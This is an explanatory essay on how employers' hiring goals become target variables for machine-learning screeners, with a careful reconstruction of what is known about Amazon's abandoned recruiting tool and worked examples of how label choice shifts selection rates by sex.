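# How the wording of a problem shapes what an AI system optimises: the Amazon hiring tool and proxy objectives

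## How a hiring goal becomes something a classifier can be trained on

Many employers use software to screen job applicants. Some of it applies rules that a person wrote, such as a minimum number of years in a trade. Much of the rest uses machine learning. A program searches records of past applicants or employees for patterns that go with a particular outcome, then scores new applicants by those patterns. Somebody must first turn what the employer wants, usually expressed in a phrase like "the most qualified applicants", into an outcome that the records contain. Researchers in machine learning, law and AI safety study this conversion because a system can predict the recorded outcome very well and still serve the employer badly. The best-known case is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon built and later dropped, after it turned out to favour men.

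### One résumé through a classifier

The usual method is supervised learning, which means learning from past cases whose outcomes are recorded. Software first converts each résumé into features, such as years of experience, degree subject and how often certain words occur. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) write X for the features and Y for the outcome the decision maker wants to know. A classifier is a function f that takes X and returns a guess at Y. If Y records whether an applicant got the job, it is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

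Nobody writes f by hand. The employer supplies n past cases, each of them a pair: the features xᵢ of one applicant, and a label yᵢ, which is the value of Y on file for that person. A loss function L puts a number on how bad a guess is. Training then searches a family of functions for the one with the smallest average loss on the past cases:

choose f to minimise (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers care about this average because they hope it approximates the expected loss on everyone who might apply, E[L(f(X), Y)]. The two can differ because a flexible model can pick up coincidences in the old files that don't hold for other applicants. Developers therefore normally run a held-out test, in which they keep some labelled cases out of training and check the model on them afterwards.

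Suppose 200 past applicants had résumés with identical features, and the employer hired 30 of them. The model has to give all 200 the same score, s. Under squared loss, the total for the group is 30(1 − s)² + 170s², which is smallest at s = 0.15, the share who got the job. In general, squared loss pushes the score towards P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of a positive label given the features.

Not every loss does this. With absolute error the total is 30(1 − s) + 170s, and the best score is 0, so the model would no longer distinguish a group in which 15% got the job from a group in which nobody did. (Real résumés are almost never identical, of course. The model has to borrow from similar ones, and its score is an estimate.)

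To turn scores into interview invitations, someone has to set a cut-off. If a wasted interview and a missed hire cost the employer the same, a cut-off of 1/2 minimises expected cost, and the applicant who scored 0.15 is not invited. If a missed hire costs nine times as much as a wasted interview, the best cut-off drops to 0.1, and the same applicant is invited. Many employers skip this reasoning and invite the top 20, so the effective cut-off depends on who else applied that week.

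### The column of labels and the employer's sentence

The employer's goal enters that procedure only through the column of recorded values of Y, the loss and the cut-off, and the sentence stating the goal is never an input. Suppose two firms have identical personnel files, and one asks its developers for "the most qualified applicants" while the other asks for "people like the ones we usually take". If both teams train on the column that records who got hired, with the same settings, they will get the same model. Firms that use the same sentence but choose different columns can get models that rank the same applicants quite differently.

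*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) separates two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The "trainer" takes in data and an objective and produces the "screener", which scores applicants. The choice of outcome enters at the trainer, and the paper describes algorithms as "exceedingly sensitive" to it. Kleinberg and colleagues are fairly hopeful about what this means for courts, which have to infer why a manager hired a salesperson but, when a trainer produces the screening rule, can look up which outcome the firm chose to predict and ask whether that choice was reasonable. This works only if the firm keeps its data and design records, which they want regulation to require.

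Barocas and colleagues accept that an explicit target makes some of the reasoning visible, but they worry more about what it leaves out. An admissions committee can consider grades, need and what a student would add to campus life without deciding exactly how much each counts against the others. A model needs a single target that combines them. The usual solution, a weighted sum of several measures, quickly becomes unwieldy and is seldom debated much. In most cases, they write, decision makers settle on a "target of convenience", one for which the data are easy to get. For instance, a college that ranks applicants by predicted grade average will favour those who take easy classes.

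Both sides of this are right, I think most readers would grant, about different employers.

 A firm can document its target with great care and still have picked it because the column happened to be there.

### Goal, target variable, label, proxy, objective

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives a simple example. A company wants software to predict which applicants would be good employees, and it defines a good employee as one who is rarely late.

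| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the employer wants from the hire, measurable or not | People who do the job well |
| Target variable | The measurable outcome that the model learns to predict | "Rarely late in the first year" |
| Label | The value of the target variable on file for one past case | Yes, for one particular employee |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the goal | Punctuality, in place of good work |
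| Objective | Everything the system has to maximise or respect | Punctuality as the target, squared loss, "invite the top 20", and any constraint on who the 20 are |

The target variable and the proxy are the same column here. It is called the target variable because the classifier is trained to predict it, and a proxy because it stands in for the hiring goal. Legal writers also use "proxy" for a feature that can reveal someone's race or sex, such as a postcode, but that is a separate problem.

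Suppose the model predicts lateness perfectly. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, poorer employees live further from the city centre and arrive late more often because of traffic and unreliable public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the model will rank them lower, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. The employer loses good workers even though the model's predictions about lateness are correct. This is a specification error, a mismatch between objective and goal that allows a system to meet the objective but fail at the goal. Testing on held-out data will not reveal it, because the held-out labels come from the same attendance records as the training labels.

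Some failures look like specification errors but are not. A model that predicts lateness badly has an ordinary accuracy problem, which more data may fix. Another employer may really want punctual staff and care about little else. Applicants with long commutes may have a strong complaint against that employer, but their complaint is about the goal, and a better target variable would not resolve it. Barocas and colleagues warn against confusing problems with the goal and problems with the target variable, which is easy to do because outsiders usually see the ranking and have to guess at the goal.

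AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Its researchers call the task of matching the objective to the goal "specification" or "outer alignment". *Outer Alignment*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, describes this as the question of whether the specified loss function matches the designers' intended goal. The related problem of inner alignment is how to get a system to aim reliably at any given objective.

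### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An employer who wants "a better gender balance" is asking about the set of people who get through, and that needs its own measure. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects or the software recommends. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Say 200 men and 100 women apply, and the employer invites 60 of the men and 21 of the women:

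selection rates: men 60/200 = 30%, women 21/100 = 21%

impact ratio for women: 21% / 30% = 0.70

The EEOC, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group (Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, 1978). This employer would have reached 0.8 by inviting three more women.

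The rule is a rough screen, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. Even when the ratio is low, the employer can defend the procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. This defence depends on how a measurable quantity relates to the goal, which the ratio does not show.

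New York City requires similar arithmetic from employers who use automated hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection includes a worked example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.979. Among the same applicants grouped by both sex and ethnicity, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. There were only 17 of these women, and the tool selected 7. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group this small, provided the auditor justifies it and still publishes the group's numbers.

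Another example in the DCWP notice is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The rate for women is 0.82 times the rate for men, and the rate for white applicants is 0.58 times the rate for Hispanic applicants. An auditor could calculate these ratios without knowing what "culture fit" means or whether it has anything to do with the work.

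The federal guidelines may not last much longer. In a 9 June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against job discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action on rescinding them in November 2026, effective January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying them. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers should keep monitoring anyway, since liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines. The calculation usefully describes outcomes whatever happens to the legal threshold.

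### Writing an instruction instead of choosing a label

In the cases so far, the employer's words affected the system only through the people who translated them into a column of data. With language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the employer can give instructions to the model directly. A developer has already trained the model, largely by having it predict text and then by tuning it to follow instructions, so the employer supplies no hiring records. A recruiter pastes in some résumés, types "rank these applicants and pick the most qualified", and gets a list back.

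In the notation used above, the sentence is now part of the input X, along with the résumés, and the model's parameters don't change. Replacing "most qualified" with "best" takes a few seconds and may or may not change the ranking, whereas changing the target variable means finding new labels and retraining the model. Both are choices of wording, and either can be a specification error. The label determines what the model learns to predict, while the instruction steers a model that has already learned associations with the word "qualified" from text the employer never saw.

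A model that follows a written instruction is harder to inspect than a trained classifier. An investigator can ask which column of data the developers trained the classifier to predict, and compare it with what the employer wanted. The instructed model has no such column, so the investigator has to work from its answers. The investigator can still calculate selection rates and impact ratios for both, because these require only a list of who applied and who got through.

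## The Amazon recruiting tool and what is known about it

Nobody outside Amazon seems to know which outcome its recruiting tool learned to predict. Nearly everything public about the tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), published that October. Dastin had five anonymous sources, all familiar with the project. Amazon does not appear to have released any data or design records, so outsiders can't check most of what they said.

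### From 2014 to early 2017

Amazon set up the team in its Edinburgh engineering hub, where it grew to around a dozen people. They had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, shortly before the company began hiring on an enormous scale. (Its headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and Dastin's article, to 575,700.)

Dastin's sources described the aim in two ways. The team was to develop AI that could crawl the web and spot people worth recruiting. One source also said that colleagues wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and "spit out the top five, and we'll hire those". Finding candidates online is a different task from ranking people who have already applied, and it isn't clear how far the team got with either. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

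The group built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from patterns in résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. They gave little weight to skills that IT applicants commonly list, such as the ability to write particular kinds of code. According to one of the five, the models favoured verbs that appear more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

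By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways, since the rest of a résumé can carry much of the same information. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and by the start of 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team.

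Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, because of problems with the underlying data. They said Amazon shut the project down, with the technology returning results "almost at random". Most retellings leave this failure out, but Meyer's *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (2018) reported it in Fortune. The British trade magazine Recruiter made a similar claim of its own in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), writing that the tool "never returned strong candidates".

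A source at Amazon told The Verge that the company had dropped the project for several reasons, and that it had eventually fixed the gender bias. Dastin's sources were much less sure that the bias had been fixed. Perhaps "fixed" meant only that the known terms no longer counted against applicants, but there is no way to tell without test results from the edited models.

### Whether recruiters used it

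Dastin's sources said that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Arab News (2018) ran what looks like an earlier version of the article under the same headline. In that version, Amazon declined to comment and affirmed its commitment to workplace diversity and equality, so writers who worked from it would not have seen the denial.

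Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presented the statement as disputing the sources' account. In the final Reuters text, which is more careful, Dastin writes that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Amazon also stressed to Spalding (2018), in *Amazon Tested AI Designed To Recruit New Employees*, that the project never got past trial and development and the company never rolled it out to a larger group.

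All of this could be true at once. During a trial, recruiters might have browsed the tool's suggestions for people to approach without using its star ratings to judge applicants. That would fit the aim of crawling the web for candidates, but it depends on a guess about what Amazon meant by "evaluate". None of these reports identifies a woman who lost a job because of the tool or gives evidence that would rule out that possibility.

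### The missing label

Dastin writes that Amazon trained the models to vet applicants "by observing patterns in resumes". In supervised learning terms, this describes the features xᵢ but not the labels yᵢ. The labels might have recorded whether Amazon interviewed a person, hired them or later rated them highly. The team might also have used no negative cases and scored each new résumé by how closely it resembled those of existing employees.

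The details Dastin does give are little help in choosing between these. For example, the low weight on common coding skills would be unsurprising under almost any label, because a skill that nearly everyone lists cannot separate one group of applicants from another.

Later writers have often added details that Dastin's article does not contain. For example, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a paper about how researchers report on their training labels, cites Dastin and describes the training set as résumés labelled by whether Amazon hired the applicant. This is a guess, though it may well be right, since hiring decisions are probably the easiest outcome to attach to an archive of applications.

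The guess matters because the usual explanation for the bias, that most of the résumés came from men, works better for some labels than for others. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, the company hires 10% of each, and women who mention a women's club do as well as other women. Although men outnumber women four to one, penalising the word "women's" would not help a model separate hires from rejections, because applicants with that word on their résumés were hired at the same 10% rate as everyone else. If the company instead hires 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word predicts rejection and the model will penalise it.

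Now suppose the team scored résumés by how closely they resembled those of past hires. Even with equal hiring rates, 80 of the 100 hires are men, so a word that appears only on women's résumés will be rare on the hires' résumés. The surplus of men could then produce the penalty even if the company treated men and women the same.

### Skewed data, a wrong target, or a model that barely worked

Writers on the case have proposed different diagnoses, which call for different repairs.

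The most common diagnosis is unrepresentative data. Dastin gives this explanation, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on auditing AI résumé screeners, also attributes the Amazon case to biased training data, which it treats as a separate mechanism from a flawed label. The evidence is that most of the archived résumés came from men. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute discrimination that enters through a biased training sample to the skewed data, not to what the algorithm does with it. The obvious fix is to collect more résumés from women or give more weight to those already in the archive.

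Whether this would have worked depends, again, on the label. It could help a model that scores by resemblance. It would not help a model trained on hiring decisions in the example where the company hires 10% of men and 5% of women. If the developers count every woman twice, the 200 women with 10 hires become 400 women with 20 hires, and the rate is still 5%. To raise the rate, they would have to give more weight to the women the company hired than to those it rejected, which would override the company's hiring decisions rather than correct the sample.

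A second diagnosis is that the models had the wrong target variable, because they learned Amazon's past hiring decisions and those decisions were a poor guide to who would do the work well. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) discusses this possibility as "measurement bias". It also raises an alternative, that women may have been systematically discouraged from technical careers, leaving fewer suitable female candidates. In that case the hiring decisions could have measured suitability fairly well, and the injustice would have occurred before Amazon made them.

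The same paper notes that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men. If it was trained to predict who was hired, it could have been equally accurate for both sexes because it had learned the company's lower hiring rate for women. Testing its accuracy on held-out data would then not have revealed a problem.

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* suggests replacing the labels with new ratings of the résumés by a diverse team of trained HR professionals, with a focus on non-discrimination, and says this might have produced quite a different classifier. It might have, though a résumé rating is still a proxy for how well someone does the job.

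Supporters of the wrong-target explanation seldom mention that, by Dastin's account, the tool often recommended unqualified people. A model that had successfully learned to copy Amazon's recruiters should have recommended people those recruiters considered qualified. So either the target was something other than past hiring decisions, or the models never learned to predict those decisions very well. Dastin's sources blamed the unqualified recommendations on problems with the data, which also conflicts with the claim in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that "the data was accurate".

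The remaining diagnosis is that the tool barely worked for anyone. The evidence is unusually direct, because people who knew the project said so. The accounts in Recruiter and The Verge call for some caution, since they may come from the same person at Amazon, and the company had an obvious interest in being known for a failed experiment rather than a sexist one. But Dastin's five sources had no such reason to play down the gender bias, and they also reported the near-random results.

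One possible cause is that the models had too many terms for the number of résumés. If one of the 500 models was trained on 5,000 past résumés, for example, it had ten terms for every résumé and could easily have fitted coincidences. Dastin does not report the number of résumés, so this is speculation. Another possible cause is that the models were trained on people who had applied to Amazon but then used to assess people found on the web, who may describe themselves quite differently.

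If the tool barely worked, the options were to train each model on more data, use fewer terms, or abandon the project, as Amazon did. A better target variable does not help if the model cannot predict it. A balanced archive would not have been enough either, because the tool might still have picked candidates at random, only with equal chances for men and women.

A near-random ranking can still discriminate. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a random score between 0 and 1, deducts 0.1 if the résumé contains "women's", and recommends everyone whose final score is above 0.8. It recommends 20% of applicants without the word and 10% of those with it. The ratio between the two rates is 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold, even though the scores carry no information about ability. A tool can therefore be both biased and inaccurate, and the Amazon models may have been both.

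The wrong target is the least supported of the three diagnoses in this case. Dastin's sources mentioned the male-dominated archive and the poor recommendations, but not the target, which later writers have had to supply.

### "Told to find the best, it learned to prefer men"

People often sum up the case in some such sentence, and both halves of it go beyond the record.

Nobody has reported what objective the team gave the models. The closest evidence is the remark about 100 résumés and the top five, which is one person's account of the product that colleagues wanted. To train a model for that product, somebody had to choose a label, and nobody has reported which one. The case is therefore not evidence that a system took the word "best" too literally, or that different wording would have led to a better tool.

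Dastin writes that, "in effect", the system "taught itself that male candidates were preferable". The reported evidence is that it penalised one word and two colleges and, according to a single source, favoured certain verbs. No one has published the size of the penalties or the shares of men and women who got five stars, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio. It is also unknown how the system rated the many women whose résumés contained neither the word "women's" nor the name of a women's college. The finding concerned technical posts, and Dastin reports nothing about gender in the ratings for other jobs.

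According to the available evidence, Amazon experimented with models that learned from résumés submitted mostly by men. For technical jobs, the models marked down some terms associated with women. They also recommended unqualified people for many kinds of job.

### Errors that retellings have added

The tool was an experiment, and the most consequential mistake is to treat it as Amazon's hiring system. Privacy International, a campaign group, makes this mistake in *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, which says that the company used the tool from 2014 to early 2017 to select qualified candidates. Even Dastin's sources, who gave a less favourable account than Amazon did, claimed only that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations.

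Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, says that Amazon canned the project "just a year later", but Amazon, which had found the problem by 2015, kept the team going until about the start of 2017. Goodman also says the software learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, whereas Dastin describes résumés submitted to the company, which would include many from people it never hired. This difference affects the diagnosis because an archive of employees' résumés alone contains no rejections to learn from.

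*Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) makes the same substitution and adds that the model associated non-white people with a lack of success. Dastin reported nothing about race. *Automating Discrimination*, a law review article, describes the 500 models as "500 attempts", after which the engineers gave up, and says that the algorithm rejected anyone who used the term "women". Dastin reported that the 500 models covered different jobs and places, and that the word lowered a candidate's rating. It is not known how often the lower rating was enough to keep someone off a list.

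*Automated Hiring at Amazon* (Wicks, Budd and colleagues, 2021) is a business-school case that its publisher labels "fictionalized". In it, the director of recruitment has an AI tool whose hires perform exceptionally well and are almost all men. This makes a better classroom dilemma than the real events because the director must weigh excellent hires against fairness. As far as anyone has reported, Amazon's executives faced no such choice. Their tool was unfair to some women and bad at finding qualified people, so they had little to lose by closing it.

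### What Amazon did next

One of Dastin's sources said Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, "this time with a focus on diversity". Amazon's undated job advert *Machine Learning Scientist* fits that description. It is for a team in Edinburgh that builds "fair systems which automate recruitment processes" and helps the company recruit diverse teams. The advert does not explain how the team turned diversity into something a model could optimise.

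A leaked internal document reveals more about the data behind a later tool, Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon's Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist*, Amazon trained it on current employees' performance reviews, résumés and application assessments to predict which applicants would succeed in a role. Presumably the reviews supplied the label, which would make the target variable closer to job performance, though recorded only for people Amazon had already hired. The document reported "precision comparable to that of the manual process". That is better than random, but the magazine does not explain what counted as a correct recommendation. If it was agreement with recruiters, the result shows that the tool could imitate them, but not whether either chose good employees. The headline presents the tool as the old one's return, but the article offers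 little evidence for this beyond their shared purpose.

In an undated account of its hiring technology, Amazon confirms that for some roles it uses machine learning to move candidates forward before a recruiter has read their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else. The company says that it studies each tool's effects on different groups before launch and monitors outcomes by gender and race afterwards, and that successful candidates are more diverse when this tool is in use. It gives no figures, does not name the target variable, and does not mention the Edinburgh experiment. CGTN (2026) reported that in April 2026 Amazon introduced Connect Talent, which interviews and screens applicants for other employers.

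## How "most qualified" and "best employees" become different target variables

Three years before Dastin's article, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) warned the EEOC that a computer could learn to reject women if an employer trained it on hiring decisions that had consistently disfavored graduates of women's colleges. This example closely resembles the Amazon case, except that it specifies the label. The testimony also warned that reasonable people will disagree about what "best" should mean, and that the choice of definition can help some groups and hurt others.

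A developer asked to find "the most qualified applicants" would use different files from one asked to find "the best employees", although the requests sound similar. The first phrase describes people on the day they apply, and the second describes people who have already done the job for a while. Neither phrase specifies a single column in those files. The first three labels below are common readings of "most qualified", and the other four are common readings of "best employees".

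| Label | What it measures | Whose judgement it contains | For whom it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | Whether the applicant got an interview | The recruiter who read the résumé | Nobody who applied |
| Hired | Whether the applicant got an offer and took it | Recruiters, interviewers and the applicant | Nobody on paper, but a "no" reveals little about people who never had an interview |
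| Credentials | Degrees, certificates, past employers | Admissions officers, examiners, and whoever decided which credentials count | People who learned the work some other way |
| Review score | A manager's rating of someone's work | The manager | Everyone the firm turned down, and recent hires |
| Sales | Revenue credited to the employee | Whoever assigns customers and territories | The same people, and staff who don't sell |
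| Tenure | How long the employee stayed | The employee, or the manager who dismissed them | Everyone the firm turned down; for current staff the file gives only a minimum |
| Promotion | Whether the employee moved up | Managers, who have to guess at potential | Everyone the firm turned down, recent hires, and people who left early |

### Labels for "most qualified"

Past shortlisting is the easiest of these to use, because it is recorded for every applicant. A model trained on it learns to imitate whoever did the shortlisting. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, had far more applicants than places and built a program from earlier admission files to sort the applicants. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's own selectors apparently had.

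Predicting who will get an interview was very different from predicting who will be hired in the one company where researchers have compared them closely. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used records from a Fortune 500 firm that recruits consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Among applicants who were interviewed, it found almost no relationship between how likely recruiters were to choose a similar applicant for an interview and whether the firm hired them. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative.

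Some of this may be an artefact, because everyone in the comparison had already impressed a recruiter, and correlations tend to shrink in a group selected that way. But Li and colleagues also used the fact that the firm assigned applications to screeners at random, and that some screeners were much stricter than others. The people whom strict screeners let through did no better afterwards than those whom lenient screeners let through, which is hard to explain if the screeners were good at spotting talent.

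The "hired" label also depends on the applicant's own decision, not just their qualifications, since an applicant who turns down an offer is recorded as a "no". A model trained on this label may mark down strong candidates because other firms want them too. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated much of the analysis with offers as the label and got similar results.

Credentials are an odd target variable because they are already on the résumé, so there is nothing to predict. They usually become the target through a points system or the habits of the people who did the shortlisting. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that employers give enormous weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, even though it may reveal very little about job skills. Employers keep doing this because the information costs them nothing.

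### Labels for "best employees"

Labels recorded after hiring are closer to what most employers want, but each reflects somebody's decision, most obviously in the case of review scores. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has rated disabled workers lower than colleagues who performed no better. The computer cannot detect this and treats the ratings as accurate.

Sales figures look more objective, but they depend on which customers someone decided to give each salesperson. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a hypothetical employer who wants personable sales staff, can't work out how to measure that, and settles for predicted sales because the numbers are easy to monitor. I doubt many managers would object to that choice.

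Tenure appeals to employers with high turnover. Evolv, a company that built software to predict which workers would leave, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped this factor because neighbourhoods in the United States are racially segregated. According to Barocas and Selbst, other companies kept using it.

Within a single firm, one group of employees can receive higher performance ratings than another and still be promoted less often. Somers, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports on a study by Li, Alan Benson and Kelly Shue of 30,000 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men on average and were less likely to quit, but they received 8.3% lower ratings for "potential" and were 14% less likely to be promoted. A developer who trained a model on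 this chain's performance ratings or tenure would be using labels that favour women on average, whereas promotion labels would favour men.

Promotion has some merit as a label. Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, a talk on the same research, notes that managing people may take different skills from the job below. A firm that promotes on current performance alone risks the "Peter Principle", moving people out of jobs they do well and into jobs they do badly. An employer recruiting future managers therefore has a decent reason to look beyond current performance to potential, but potential is, in Shue's words, "fundamentally imagined and subjective".

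### Outcomes that exist only for people the firm let in

All four labels for "best employees" are missing for everyone the firm rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. It affects testing as well as training. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having to judge a new system with data from the decision process it is supposed to improve. A held-out test on past hires can't show how well a model ranks the sort of person the firm never hired.

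Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that biased hiring doesn't have to produce a biased model, and that the direction of the bias depends on the label. In an invented example, men and women apply for a job with equally good résumés. Half of each sex would perform at 0.8 in the job and half at 0.4. An interviewer can tell which half an applicant belongs to, but nothing in the file records it. The firm hires all of the men and only the stronger half of the women.

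Suppose the model can tell the men's résumés from the women's. If the label is "hired", the men average 1.0 and the women 0.5, so the model copies the firm's bias. If the label is performance and the developer uses only the people hired, the men average 0.6 and the women 0.8. The model now favours women, because the firm's harsher standard for women kept weaker female candidates out of the data. If the developer instead assigns a performance of zero to everyone the firm rejected, the women's average falls to 0.4, below the men's 0.6, and the model favours men again.

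Rambachan and Roth call the middle result "bias reversal", and it requires fairly strong conditions. The decision maker must hold one group to a higher standard, know something useful that the file leaves out, and choose people at least partly on that knowledge. The recorded outcome must also be accurate for both groups, which is doubtful when the people who did the hiring also write the reviews. So I wouldn't rely on past discrimination to correct itself in this way. The result does rule out the common assumption that a biased history has one predictable effect.

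A firm can also address the gap by letting in some of the applicants it knows least about and seeing how they do. Li and colleagues compared two models built to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The other used the optimistic end of each estimate's range, so between two applicants with the same estimate, it chose the one whose estimate was less certain.

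| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Estimated share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model that values uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

The last column is an estimate because of the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues had to use the results of people who were interviewed to infer what would have happened to similar people who weren't. This works only if recruiters weren't acting on important information that the researchers lacked, which is plausible because recruiters chose from much the same résumé data and never met the applicants.

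The two models share a target variable, and the large difference between them comes from the selection rule, so changing the label is not the only way to change who gets selected. The label still matters, though. For a small group of employees whose later ratings and promotions were on file, the models that predicted hiring seemed to track both outcomes better than a model trained to mimic the recruiters.

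### Why the choice of target changes group outcomes

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), the law review article that much of this literature builds on, argues that the choice among competing target variables can determine whether a hiring model has an adverse impact. Passi and Barocas give three reasons for this, which call for different remedies.

The quality the employer selects for may be unevenly distributed across groups, as punctuality was in Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, and more accurate data won't remove the resulting gap. The employer has to ask whether the quality is worth selecting for, and whether another target would serve the business as well with a smaller gap. Under US law, an employer may be liable for a disparity it could have avoided without much harm to its business.

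The quality may also be measured less accurately for some groups. Passi and Barocas give the example of criminal justice, where developers often treat arrests as a record of crime, though that record is racially biased. As with the attendance records in the punctuality example, a held-out test won't expose the problem. An employer with biased review scores has the same problem and would have to find an outcome that is recorded more fairly.

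Finally, the target may be harder to predict for some groups from the available features. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC about a firm where a few older employees excel at a job but don't share the credentials of their younger and more numerous colleagues who also excel. Even if the performance labels were fair, the model would learn mostly the credentials of good young employees and overlook good older applicants. The firm needs more examples, better features, or a target that the existing features predict about equally well for everyone.

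Most of this literature treats target choice as a hazard, but *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) also treats it as an opportunity. When several targets are reasonable, many models are defensible, including some that predict one target well and others that combine several. A developer can search these models for one with smaller gaps in selection rates between groups. The paper's motivating case is a health-care algorithm that produced racial disparities because it predicted patients' costs, disparities that a different target would have avoided.

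### Eight applicants and two scores

In an invented example, eight people apply for four jobs. One model, trained on past hiring decisions, estimates how likely the firm would have been to hire each applicant. Another, trained on reviews of past hires, predicts each applicant's job performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Applicant | Sex | Past-hire score | Predicted-performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
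| A | Man | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B | Man | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | Man | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| D | Man | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E | Woman | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| F | Woman | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| G | Woman | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| H | Woman | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the firm takes the top four by past-hire score, it gets A, B, C and E. Their mean predicted performance is

(0.62 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.63

If it takes the top four by predicted performance, it gets E, B, G and A, with a mean of

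(0.75 + 0.70 + 0.68 + 0.62) / 4 = 0.6875

The only change is that G replaces C, and this happens without a new rule about gender. Because the groups are so small, this one swap changes the selection rates from 75% of men and 25% of women to 50% of each, and raises the impact ratio for women from 0.33 to 1.

Each list scores highest on its own measure. The first four have a mean past-hire score of 0.7125, against 0.65 for the second four. A developer who tested each model on held-out cases of its own label could find that both work very well. Neither this test nor the employer's phrase "most qualified" shows which list to use, because the phrase could describe C, whom the firm would probably have hired, or G, who will probably do better work.

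The case for the second list depends on G's 0.68 being about right, and that is the least certain number in the table. Her past-hire score is 0.45, so the firm has hired fewer than half of the applicants who resembled her, and it has performance records only for those it hired. It knows more about people like C, since it hired 70% of them. Even so, the swap would leave the firm worse off only if G's true performance were below 0.45.

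The numbers in this example are invented, so they show only that such a reversal is possible. If the sexes in the table were swapped, the performance score would favour men. The effect also depends on how selective the firm is. With seven jobs to fill, both scores reject only H, so the choice of target makes no difference.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score above 500

The firm in that example had both labels and could choose between them, but real developers often can't. The best account of how they end up with a target comes from Passi and Barocas, who did six months of fieldwork in car finance in 2017. One of them worked as a data scientist in the core team of the company they studied, and they draw on more than 50 interviews. The names of the company and its staff are pseudonyms.

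CarCorp collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. It sells these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager, Brian, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some of his colleagues thought quality depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so the team came to treat quality as financeability, meaning whether the person could get a loan. Dealers had different standards, so the team decided to predict which dealer would be most likely to finance each lead.

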